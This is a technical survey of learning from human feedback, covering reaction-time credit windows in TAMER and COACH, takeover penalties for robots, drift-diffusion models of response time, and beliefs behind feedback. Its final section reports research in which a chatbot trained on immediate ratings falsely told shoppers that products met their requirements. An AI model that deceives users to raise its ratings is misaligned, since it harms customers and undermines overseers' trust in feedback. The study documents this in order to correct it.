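Knox and Stone gave no credit to anything that happened less than 0.2 seconds before a signal, reasoning that people can't respond faster. They based this on W. E. Hockley's 1984 study of response times in visual search. For Mountain Car, they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a signal comes at the end of an action, that action gets no credit, and the three before it, counting back, get 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375.

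Warnell and colleagues trained assistants to play an Atari bowling game and used a much longer window, from 0.2 to 4 seconds. At about 20 game frames per second, each signal covers some 76 frames. They compared a nearly identical window with Knox and Stone's suggested gamma distribution, which peaks early and then tails off. The assistants learned better with the long window, probably because trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen and so gave feedback two to four seconds after the throw. The gamma distribution gives this period only about 1 percent of the credit, while the long window gives it just over half. Only eight or nine people trained with each version, but such a large difference in credit makes the explanation convincing.

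Most of the delay in bowling therefore came from the time between the throw and the pins falling, not from the trainer's reaction time. A trainer might respond to the falling pins within half a second, but the feedback was about a throw several seconds earlier. Knox and Stone had already listed tasks with delayed results as a problem for future work.

A delay that suits one task can be badly wrong for another, even with the same learning algorithm. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced the COACH algorithm and tried it on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They assumed that the person's feedback had a fixed delay of six actions, or 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to a different task and used a delay of one action, or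 just over a second.

COACH also gives some credit to older actions, through a decaying record called an eligibility trace. For ordinary feedback on the wheeled robot, an action's credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a special reward of +4, the credit took almost four minutes to halve, which was longer than the training of any one behaviour, so the reward reinforced almost everything the robot had done so far. The trainer used it to reward a whole sequence in which the robot turned towards a cylinder, drove up to it and stopped.

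### Praise for improvement

An assistant that knows which action a signal refers to still has to know what the signal measures. TAMER treats the signal as a label for the action, so a good action should earn roughly the same praise whenever the assistant takes it. Knox and Stone suspected that this wasn't quite true, because they expected trainers to raise their standards as the assistant improved, but they hadn't tested it.

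MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers learned beforehand that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a roundabout route to avoid them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. The worker rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

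Each dog followed a script. It behaved according to its label in the first two rounds, but in the third round every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared ratings of the first step of that round, which was the same action in the same place for everyone.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
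| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad before and to punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback depends on the assistant's current policy, or how it currently chooses actions. Their finding is stronger evidence for this than the common observation that trainers give less feedback over time, which could just mean that they get tired.

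They propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward, as in MILE, and V(s) is here the expected total if the assistant follows its usual policy from state s. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the assistant would normally do. Jeon and colleagues' model of praise also compares the robot's behaviour with an expectation, but here the expectation is what the robot usually does.

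For someone who minds the rug, crossing both tiles is worth −4, crossing one is worth −1 and the detour is worth 1. If the robot always crosses both tiles and then tries crossing one, the advantage is 3 and the person praises it. Once the robot always takes the detour, crossing one tile has an advantage of −2 and the person scolds it. Praise for the detour also fades as the robot takes it more often. If the robot takes the detour half the time and crosses both tiles otherwise, the detour's advantage is 2.5. At 90 percent it is 0.5, and when the robot always takes the detour it is 0. A robot that treated these numbers as fixed labels would conclude that the person had stopped liking the detour, when only its own behaviour had changed.

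The dog experiment supports policy dependence better than it supports this particular formula. An alright dog that repeated its usual route was neither improving nor getting worse, so the advantage should have been about zero, but people punished it. The formula also predicts lower ratings for the good dogs, whose behaviour had deteriorated, than for the alright dogs, but the experiment found no significant difference between the two groups. Perhaps people punish a pupil for failing to improve. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many workers took part. They also point out that a trainer can't see the assistant's policy and has to estimate it from the assistant's actions, so the trainer's idea of what is usual may not match the policy.

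### What goes wrong under each reading

MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which praise taught TAMER the wrong behavior. They wanted the wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first rewarded it for staying still by the ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large signal, and then taught it to approach the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward, it drove forward. One press was much less than TAMER had predicted for staying, so the reward lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the rewarded action more likely.

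COACH learned five behaviours on this robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three and tended to forget earlier lessons. But a co-author did all the training and deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for, such as tapering off praise, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two would perform with ordinary users.

TAMER has worked well with people who had no stake in it. Nine trainers taught it Tetris, and by the third game it cleared an average of 66 lines. In the bowling game, 15 minutes of training produced assistants that beat six of their nine trainers. TAMER only needs to rank the actions correctly, so these results don't show that the trainers' feedback stayed constant. Praise that continues but gets weaker causes problems, while a trainer who stops praising altogether does no harm because TAMER's updates skip moments without feedback. Most of the Tetris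 trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game.

Another approach treats feedback as ordinary reward, to be added up over time. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, showed that this often fails because people give more praise than punishment. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards a goal and −0.5 for every step back. A robot that maximizes its total reward can pace back and forth forever, gaining 0.5 each time, whereas reaching the goal would end the episode and stop the rewards. In their experiment with a small grid, 86.6 percent of trainers created such a loop. The assistants did best when they counted only immediate feedback, and did much worse as they gave more weight to future feedback.

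The problem largely disappeared when reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start without ending the task. Praise could then continue, and assistants did well at every discount factor below 1. Far-sighted assistants also had an advantage over TAMER, because they could learn where the goal was as well as which steps led to it, and could adapt if something blocked the route. But problems returned when the algorithm updated its estimates mainly for places near the robot, as many algorithms for larger tasks do.

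The numbers assigned to feedback are also partly arbitrary. *Learning Something from Nothing* points out that if "ok" counts as +1, nothing in the feedback determines whether "good" should count as +3 or +17. A likelihood model avoids this choice by using the probability of each word under each hypothesis.

The harm from assuming the wrong delay also depends on what the signal measures. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if people's feedback equals the advantage. The proof uses the fact that advantages average to zero when the assistant follows its usual policy. Feedback about later actions that spills over onto an earlier one therefore adds noise but no systematic bias. If people instead praise every good step equally, an earlier action can get credit just because a lot of praise followed it.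 People scolded the alright dogs for their usual behaviour, so real feedback may not average to zero.

### Penalties before a takeover

When TAMER and COACH were developed, the main signal was a button for praise or blame. Much current work on robots instead uses takeovers, where a person takes control from the robot, but researchers still have to decide which earlier actions prompted the signal. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before the takeover as bad, while Luo and colleagues penalised only the last step.

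Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, take a middle course. Their robot arm learns a task from 20 demonstrations, and a second network then learns corrections to its movements while a person supervises and takes over when needed. Each takeover reduces the reward of the three preceding steps:

penalty = 0.05 × 0.6^i

Here i counts steps back from the takeover, starting at 0 for the last step before it. The penalties for i = 0, 1 and 2 are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. They decrease because the researchers are less certain that earlier steps contributed to the problem. The arm acts seven times a second, so the three steps cover about 0.43 seconds.

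This gives half of the total penalty to a step that began 0.14 seconds before the takeover. Under Knox and Stone's 0.2-second rule, that is too recent for anyone to have reacted to it. Their Mountain Car window would give that step no credit and would put 43 percent of the credit on steps too old for *Res-HIL* to penalise. The mismatch may do little harm, because people take over in response to where a movement is heading, consecutive movements are usually similar, and the learning algorithm passes part of each penalty back to earlier steps.

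In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Wu, Huang and colleagues penalised only the first 0.1-second step under human control. They reasoned that a takeover marks a bad situation, but that the person's driving afterwards shouldn't count as bad. However, the algorithm stores the penalty with the person's first action, so the penalty affects the car's preceding action only indirectly, through the estimated value of the situation that action led to.

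The penalties also differ greatly in size. Wu and colleagues set the penalty for a takeover at 10, the same as for a collision and equal in size to the reward for reaching the destination. In *Res-HIL*, the reward for success is also 10, but the total penalty for a takeover is at most about 0.1, and only the first two takeovers in each attempt are penalized. A needless takeover, which people made quite often with the competent arm in Wang and colleagues' experiment, therefore does much less damage under the *Res-HIL* penalty.

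Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the penalty on an easy task, inserting a peg into a hole. The full method reached 100 percent success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, the robot reached 92 percent after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Without copying the person's corrections, it reached only 20 percent, so on this task the robot learned more from the corrections than from the timing. The test doesn't show that three fading penalties are better than one, because the researchers only compared them with no penalty. Wu and colleagues' comparisons don't show this either, and because they used a model of a human driver whose takeovers followed fixed conditions, they didn't test the effect of differences between people's reaction delays.

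Other recent methods also use the period before a takeover. According to Iavorskaia and colleagues, Sirius labels a fixed window of steps before the takeover as poor and excludes them from imitation learning. PACT (2026) instead learns from demonstrations what progress looks like and uses this to find the stretch where the robot went wrong. Such a method could trace the failure to a bad grasp several seconds before the person took over, if its model of progress detects that the grasp was bad.

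## Response time and the strength of a preference

When someone picks one of two routes on a screen, the choice shows which route they prefer, and the time they take can show how strongly they prefer it. The person is responding to a known pair of routes, whereas if they react late to a moving robot, the assistant has to guess which of the robot's actions they meant.

Psychologists often describe response times with the drift-diffusion model. While considering two options, the person keeps a running tally of evidence that starts at 0. The tally drifts towards the better option at a speed v, which is the difference in value between the two, and random noise pushes it back and forth along the way. The person picks the better option if the tally reaches +a first, and the worse one if it reaches −a first. A cautious person has a high barrier a, because they want more evidence before choosing.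 The model gives

P(choose the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If the options are equally good, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β = 2a. People with a higher barrier therefore choose more slowly and more reliably.

If each choice of the better option counts as +1 and each choice of the worse one as −1, the mean choice is tanh(av). Dividing this by the mean time gives v / a, which is proportional to the gap in value however large the gap is, whereas the choice probability flattens out near 1 as the gap grows.

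The following numbers are for a = 1. The last column uses the ratio of Fisher information to compare how precisely the assistant can estimate v from timed and untimed choices if it knows the barrier.

| Gap in value (v) | Probability of choosing the better option | Mean time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
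| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 34 |

The person makes 18 mistakes per thousand choices when the gap is 2, and 2 per thousand when it is 3. Using choices alone, the assistant has to detect that small difference to tell the gaps apart. The mean response times differ by almost a third, which is much easier to detect. Near indifference, choices are more informative than response times. Gaps of 0.2 and 0.4 have nearly the same mean time, but the person picks the better option noticeably more often when the gap is 0.4.

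*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop that shows people one product at a time. Most people skip almost everything, so the skips don't help the shop tell a product someone slightly dislikes from one they would never buy, but the time they take to skip it might.

Timing also helps distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones when β is unknown. Suppose the careful person has a = 2 and v = 0.5, and the careless one has a = 0.5 and v = 2. Both pick the better option 88 percent of the time, but the careful person takes 3.05 units of time on average and the careless one takes 0.19. The assistant can use choices and response times together to estimate a and v separately, as long as the tally is equally noisy for everyone.

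### A quick detour and a slow one

For a single choice, the model also gives a simple likelihood ratio. If a person picks an option after deliberating for a time t, the ratio for a gap of v₁ in that option's favor over a gap of v₂ is

exp(a(v₁ − v₂) − (v₁² − v₂²)t / 2)

The first term comes from the choice and the second from the response time. Because the second term contains only squares, response time can't distinguish two people whose preferences are equally strong but opposite.

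In the rug example, the gap in the detour's favor is 5 for someone who minds and −1 for someone who doesn't. With β = 1, the barrier is 0.5, and if the person chooses the detour at time t, the likelihood ratio in favor of minding is exp(3 − 12t). If one unit of time is ten seconds, someone who minds takes 1.0 seconds on average to choose, and someone who doesn't takes 2.3.

| Time before picking the detour | Ratio for "minds" |
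|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0 |
| 2.5 seconds | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 0.05 |

If response time is ignored, choosing the detour is evidence that the person minds the rug route, with a ratio of 3.7 to 1. Choosing it quickly is stronger evidence that they mind, but choosing it after five seconds is evidence that they don't, with a ratio of 20 to 1. Someone who minded would very probably have decided sooner, so a person who hesitates this long is more likely to have only a slight preference for the rug route and to have chosen the detour by mistake.

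The ratio depends heavily on the barrier. Picking the detour after one second has a ratio of only 1.3 for a careless person with a barrier of 0.25, but about 120 for a cautious person with a barrier of 1, because the cautious person's tally could hardly have gone so far so fast without a strong preference.

### How people interpret hesitation

People make similar inferences about each other. *A rational model of people’s inferences about others’ preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) describes a friend who immediately picks a movie over a hike but takes a long time to pick a movie over a museum. You would guess that she likes museums more than hiking, even though she chose the movie both times. The researchers model this inference by applying Bayes' rule to the drift-diffusion model, with a normal prior over how much the friend likes each option.

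In the first experiment, 415 participants watched videos of a person choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds, and rated the strength of the person's preference from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong). Each additional second lowered the rating by 2.9 points on average, from about 36 for the quickest choices to about 19 for the slowest. Forty participants gave the maximum rating regardless of how long the choice took.

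The second experiment tested the movie and museum inference on 478 people. They saw someone pick A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9, and then predicted a choice between B and C. The choices alone don't show which of the two the person prefers, but participants leaned towards C by 8 points, on a scale where 50 means "very likely". When the person had instead picked B over A quickly and C over A slowly, participants leaned towards B by 14.5 points. The model predicted equally strong leanings in the two cases, so people seem to find speed more informative about an option that someone chose than about one they rejected. When the choices alone were enough to determine the answer, participants leaned towards the correct option by 22 to 25 points.

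Three more experiments, each with about 480 people, described the person choosing as either meticulous or careless. In all three, participants inferred a stronger preference when the choice was quick and when the person was careful. The model predicts that speed matters more when the person is careful, as in the rug example. This effect appeared in only one experiment, where the evidence was weak (p = 0.038) and only a quarter of the participants reliably identified the careless person as careless. People may therefore treat care and speed as two separate signs of a strong preference, whereas in the model the meaning of one depends on the other.

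These experiments test what observers infer but can't show whether the inferences are right, because the experimenters set how long the person in the videos took to choose. On that question, Gates and colleagues cite earlier studies of gambles, food, and choices between money now and money later, in which people decided faster when their preferences were stronger.

### Learning from many timed choices

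To estimate the ratio v / a, an assistant has to divide the person's mean choice by their mean response time. Dividing each choice by its own time and averaging the results is wrong, because a single very quick choice can make that average enormous. Suppose someone picks the same option twice, once after 0.1 units of time and once after 0.9, and each choice is coded as 1. The mean choice divided by the mean time is 2, but the separate ratios are 10 and 1.1, which average 5.6.

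Li and colleagues therefore add up the choices and the times for each pair of options, then divide the total for the choices by the total for the times. If an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, so is this ratio, and ordinary linear regression recovers the weights up to a constant factor, which is enough to rank the options. They used the method in a program that tries to find a person's favorite option within a fixed amount of the person's time. The program asks about some pairs, estimates the person's preferences, drops the options that look worst, and repeats until one is left.

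To test the method, the researchers took three datasets of human choices and response times, fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, and simulated how that participant would answer the program's questions. The program picked the wrong favorite less often when it used response times than when it used only choices. A version that ignored times and concentrated on close pairs did worse than both. It chose questions using early estimates of which pairs were close, and close pairs take longer to answer. The simulated participants followed the same model that the method assumes, so the test shows only that the method works for people with realistic barriers and preferences if that model is correct.

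Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid the division altogether. For a choice z, coded as +1 or −1, that took time t, they minimise

(t / 2) × g² − z × g

where g is the predicted ratio of the mean choice to the mean time. For one choice the minimum is at g = z / t, but minimising the sum over many choices combines them correctly. In the example with the two answers, it gives 2. Under the drift-diffusion model with a fixed barrier, this sum is also the negative log-likelihood, up to constants that don't affect the answer. But the method doesn't require that model. It needs only a family of functions g that includes the true ratio, so it also works for other models, including "race" models in which each option has its own tally and there can be more than two.

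Echenique and colleagues also tested their method on real response times from an earlier experiment, in which people chose between an amount of money now and another amount later. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted another 40, getting 6 percent wrong on average. Using response times led to better predictions than using choices alone, and it also made the participants appear more patient. About 95 percent of the response times fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, which is more than one would expect, so real times probably varied less than the model implied.

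Someone who rates outputs of a language model or an image generator usually sees each pair only once. An assistant then has to estimate the mean time for a pair from other, similar pairs, and errors in this estimate can distort the learned reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a method that is less sensitive to them. It starts with a rough reward r̃, learned from choices alone, and a rough estimate t̂ of the mean time. With the barrier set to 1, it then looks for the reward gap r that minimises the average of

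(z − (t − t̂) × r̃ − r × t̂)²

Suppose the true gap is 2, so the mean time is 0.48, but the estimate t̂ is 0.58. Dividing the mean choice by this estimate gives a gap of 1.66. With a rough reward of 1.8, the corrected method gives 1.97. Its middle term compares the actual time with the estimated one and cancels most of the error. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in the time estimate and the rough reward, so it is small if either estimate is good.

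Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error in rewards learned from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, but grows much more slowly when response times are included. In a simulation with 2,000 pairs and a barrier of 2.5, adding response times halved the mean squared error in the learned rewards, from 20.2 to 10.1. The regret from using those rewards to make choices fell by only 18 percent. This makes sense because response times mostly reveal the size of the gap between two options' rewards, and picking the better option requires only the gap's sign. The size would matter more for an assistant weighing a risky plan against a safe one.

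They also tested the method on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times using an existing model of image preferences. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method would handle real people's response times.

### Other reasons for a quick or slow choice

An assistant measures the total time before a choice, which includes reading the options and anything else the person does first. Suppose someone in the rug example spends 1.5 seconds reading and then takes one second to pick the detour. That one second of deliberation should give a ratio of 6.0 for minding. If the assistant treats all 2.5 seconds as deliberation, it gets a ratio of 1 and learns nothing about whether the person minds.

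Li and colleagues assume that reading takes a known, fixed time that the assistant can subtract. Their program did about as well when they left the reading time in. Adding a constant to every time makes strong and weak preferences look more alike but keeps their order. For example, a constant of 0.5 turns ratios of 2 and 3 into 0.98 and 1.20. The same error can matter much more for a single judgement, like the one about the rug.

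A constant reading time is also a poor assumption for text. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time may depend on the text, although researchers often treat it as constant for images. Their method limits the effect of small errors in the assumed reading time. It would probably still have trouble if an annotator compared two long essays and then two short replies, unless its estimate of the mean time accounted for length.

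Distraction only adds time, which makes slow choices less trustworthy than quick ones. Suppose the person has a 10 percent chance of being distracted, and any total time up to ten seconds is equally likely when they are. The ratio for picking the detour after five seconds then rises from 0.05 to 0.75, making the choice almost no evidence. The ratio for picking it after one second barely changes, so an assistant that allows for distraction can still learn from quick choices. Li and colleagues list unreliable attention as a limitation of their method, especially with crowdworkers, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out the affected responses.

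A hard comparison is a more serious problem. In Gates and colleagues' version of the model, the drift is the gap in value multiplied by the person's sensitivity to it. Two dense contracts might differ greatly in value, but if the difference is hard to see, the tally drifts slowly. The person then takes as long and makes as many mistakes as if the contracts were almost equally good. The assistant can't tell from the choices and times for this pair whether the values are close or the comparison is hard, so it needs another measure of difficulty.

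Habit has the opposite effect. Someone who always takes the detour may start with a tally already close to the detour's barrier. Suppose the barrier is 1, the tally starts at 0.8, and the person is indifferent between the routes. They will pick the detour 90 percent of the time and take 0.36 units of time on average to choose. The ratio of the mean choice to the mean time is 0.8 / 0.36, or about 2.2, so the assistant wrongly infers a strong preference for the detour.

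The times a person goes against a habit can reveal it. In the basic model, a person takes the same time on average to choose either option, even when one is a mistake. The person with the habit takes 0.25 on average to pick the detour but 1.32 to pick the rug route. An assistant that sees enough of both choices could notice this difference and correct for it. Echenique and colleagues extend their method to starting points that vary from one choice to the next. Such variation can explain why people's errors on difficult tasks are sometimes faster than their correct answers. A habit is harder to handle because it shifts the starting point in the same direction every time.

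Some researchers see fast choices as intuitive and slow ones as deliberate, whatever the strength of the preference. Gates and colleagues disagree, citing studies which found that differences in preference strength could explain the same results. A particular fast choice could still be habitual, especially if the person makes it every day.

### Comparing times only within a group

People also differ in how quickly they read and click, and in how cautious they are. An assistant that pools their response times might mistake a fast annotator for one with strong preferences. To avoid this, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator in one session or those between texts that are about equally complex. The method assumes that faster choices within a group tend to reflect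 stronger preferences.

Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary one at the end, with a strength of 0. It then looks for a reward that makes this ranking probable. Each place in the ranking works like a Boltzmann choice among the comparisons that are left, with predicted reward gaps as their values. For an annotator who answered one question in one second and another in three, with predicted gaps s₁ and s₂, the probability of the ranking is

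exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

If the gap is 2 for the faster answer and 0.5 for the slower one, the formula gives 0.46; swapping them gives 0.14. The imaginary comparison penalises negative gaps, which would mean that the annotator had picked the worse option. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann formula for choices without times.

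Ranking response times also limits the effect of distraction. If an annotator takes a break and answers after ten minutes, that comparison can at most become the slowest in its group, and an answer after thirty seconds might have ranked the same. The comparisons still have to be grouped well, because if a session contains both long and short texts, the ranking partly reflects their length.

In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues gave each group its own speed and tried several ways of generating response times. Their method performed as well as one that used only choices, with 61 to 83 percent as much data. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the times at random, so it came from the information in the times. They also tested the method on language modelling and control tasks, but used other signs of preference strength, such as how many annotators agreed. None of these tests used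 response times from real people.

An assistant may also meet someone whose preferences are unlike those of anyone in its training data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that choices alone aren't enough in this case, but only for a very simple transformer that adapts through a fixed linear rule. Given enough choices, the logistic regression that Li and colleagues used as their baseline would recover the new person's preferences without response times, so the problem lies in the learning system. The proof that response times solve the problem averages over many people who share the same preferences, because the ratio needs averages.

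In simulations, adding response times raised a small GPT-2 model's accuracy on new kinds of people from 69 to 88 percent, while its accuracy on familiar kinds fell slightly, from 93 to 91 percent. The experiments also used real data from 42 people who chose between pairs of food items, knowing that they would receive a random item from the pair they chose. After 16 example choices from a new group, the model predicted 70.5 percent of the group's other choices correctly with response times and 63.1 percent without them. After four examples, the figures were 60.5 and 58.1 percent. Both improvements are much smaller than the 19-point gain in the simulations, as one would expect if real response times have many causes.

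### Deciding when to stop looking

The basic drift-diffusion model has a fixed barrier. But in many decisions, people choose as they go whether to gather more information, and the point at which they stop can show how bad a mistake or a further delay would be for them.

Suppose someone has to book one of two hotels that look equally good. Reading each review takes time they value at c, and each review favors the better hotel with probability 0.7. If they book the worse hotel, they lose L. A sensible strategy is to read until one hotel is ahead by a certain number of favorable reviews.

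| Lead required before booking | Average number of reviews read | Probability of booking the worse hotel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 0.07 |

Waiting for a lead of two instead of one takes 2.4 more reviews on average and reduces the risk of a mistake by about 14 percentage points. This is worthwhile only if c, the cost of reading a review, is less than 5.9 percent of L, the cost of a bad booking. Waiting for a lead of three is worthwhile only if c is less than 2.8 percent of L. So for someone who consistently stops at two, c is between 2.8 and 5.9 percent of L. If the assistant knows that a bad booking costs them $100, it can infer that reading a review costs them between $2.80 and $5.90.

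The stopping point shows only how much a person values their time relative to how much they care about the outcome. A person who books a hotel after reading one review might be very busy, or they might hardly care which hotel they get. A slow decision can therefore mean that the person cares a lot about the outcome, as when someone spends a week choosing a surgeon. This is almost the reverse of the basic model's conclusion that a slow choice suggests the options are about equally good.

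In *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020), Daniel Jarrett and Mihaela van der Schaar model a person who chooses which information to acquire, when to stop and what to decide, under time pressure that can depend on the situation. From this behavior, their method estimates how the person trades off accuracy, speed and the cost of information. It can use evidence besides response time, such as the order in which a doctor requests tests, which also depends on these trade-offs.

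*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time Problems* (Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy, 2023) shows when stopping behavior is consistent with any costs at all. The person makes decisions in several settings, where information costs the same but mistakes have different costs. Their behavior is consistent if they couldn't do better by changing their final decisions or by swapping their ways of gathering information between settings. The method then returns a set of possible costs, much like the range for the hotel reviews.

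The hotel example illustrates the second check. Suppose someone waits for a lead of three when a mistake would cost $50, but books after a single review when it would cost $500. Their expected loss from mistakes is about $154 over the two bookings. Swapping the strategies would reduce it to about $51 with the same total reading. No cost per review would make this behavior optimal, so an assistant that assumed the person was stopping optimally would be wrong about them whatever cost it inferred.

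Real people sometimes misjudge when to stop deliberating. Gates and colleagues describe experiments in which participants had limited time and earned money for each choice. They spent too long on low-stakes choices between similar options, and earned significantly more when the researchers imposed a cutoff. An assistant that watched them take a long time to choose between two nearly identical snacks could conclude that their time was worth very little, or that the choice of snack mattered a lot to them.

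## What the person knew when they gave the feedback

Someone who has read ten hotel reviews may book a different hotel from someone who has read one, even if both want the same things. People choose based on what they expect to happen, so their feedback reflects both their preferences and their beliefs at the time. After learning something new, they may give the opposite feedback even though their preferences haven't changed.

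The Boltzmann formula can represent this if the reward of an option becomes its expected reward under the person's beliefs:

P(c | θ, b) ∝ exp(β × Σ b(o | c) × r(o, θ))

Here b(o | c) is the probability the person gives to outcome o if they pick option c, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes.

Suppose the person doesn't mind the robot being on the rug, so a clean crossing is worth 2 and the detour is worth 1. Muddy wheel tracks would lower the value of the crossing by 6 for someone who hates mud and by nothing for someone who doesn't care. In the morning, the person puts the chance of mud at 5 percent and approves the rug route over the detour. At β = 1, someone who hates mud compares an expected value of 1.7 with 1 and approves with probability 0.67, while someone who doesn't care compares 2 with 1 and approves with probability 0.73. The likelihood ratio for hating mud is 0.91, so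 the approval is almost no evidence about whether the person hates mud.

In the afternoon the person finds tracks on the rug and expects them every time after that. For someone who hates mud, the rug route is now worth −4, so picking the detour has a likelihood ratio of 3.7, the same as in the first rug example. Together, the two choices favor hating mud by 3.4 to 1.

An assistant that assumed the person had known about the mud all along would treat the morning's approval as 109-to-1 evidence that they don't care about mud. After the afternoon's choice, it would still favor that mistaken conclusion by about 30 to 1.

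The assistant can't observe a person's beliefs or preferences, so if they approve the route, it can't tell from the approval whether they don't care about mud or don't expect any. Unfinished trajectories raise a similar problem. If a clip ends with the robot at the edge of the rug, a viewer who expects it to turn will like the clip better than one who expects it to carry on. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies how to learn a reward from choices between such clips.

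### Ratings that come before the outcome

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. The people usually judge an answer right after reading it, before acting on it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that such ratings reward an assistant for raising expectations. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

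foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the person's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from a model of the world that ignores the conversation

U(s) is the total reward the person will get if the world is in state s and they act on what they have heard. In both cases the assistant can do better by leading the person to a better decision. But it can also increase the foresight value by changing the person's beliefs about s, without improving the outcome.

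Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. A purchase that suits the customer at the lowest price is worth 1, an unsuitable purchase is worth −1, and leaving without buying is worth 0. If the chatbot admits that nothing fits, the customer leaves, and both values are 0. If it falsely claims that one of them has 8K and the customer is 90 percent sure this is true, they buy it expecting 0.8 and actually get −1. The foresight value therefore favors the lie, and the hindsight value favors the truth. (A chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings did make this kind of claim, about two televisions at once.)

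Liang and colleagues simulate what happens after the assistant gives advice and show the evaluator the result before asking for a judgment. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and sometimes unethical, because people would have to live with bad advice. The simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors don't depend on the assistant's answers, so the assistant can't get a better rating by causing them.

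The experiments on hindsight feedback used chatbots that advise people on products, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot saw a table of three options, each with a price and eight features, and the customer had to ask about the features. A larger language model played the customer, made the purchase and compared the service of two chatbots. For ordinary training, it compared them right after the conversations, while for hindsight training it was first told whether the option it had picked met its requirement.

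With immediate ratings, one small language model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, which supports the argument that the simulation needn't be very accurate.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, each of whom shopped for one product with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants got a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about the options, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to measure the share of people who regretted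 their decision.

| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 0.64 | 0.23 |

In the first row alone, the two chatbots look about equally good. But immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot with hindsight training and had no detectable correlation with it for the other. A rating of 4 is therefore some evidence of a good purchase if it was given to the chatbot with hindsight training, and almost none if it was given to the other.

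This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, but the setting favored hindsight. Participants pursued a requirement the researchers had given them, and they learned the outcome within minutes and without ambiguity. The training involved no people, though Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against real ones in ten scenarios, with 30 people each. It preferred the same chatbot as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. Ten scenarios is not many, however, and a majority vote doesn't show how much people disagreed. The shopping task is also narrow, although training on it also changed results elsewhere. Average accuracy on a separate set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell slightly to 0.43 with ordinary training.

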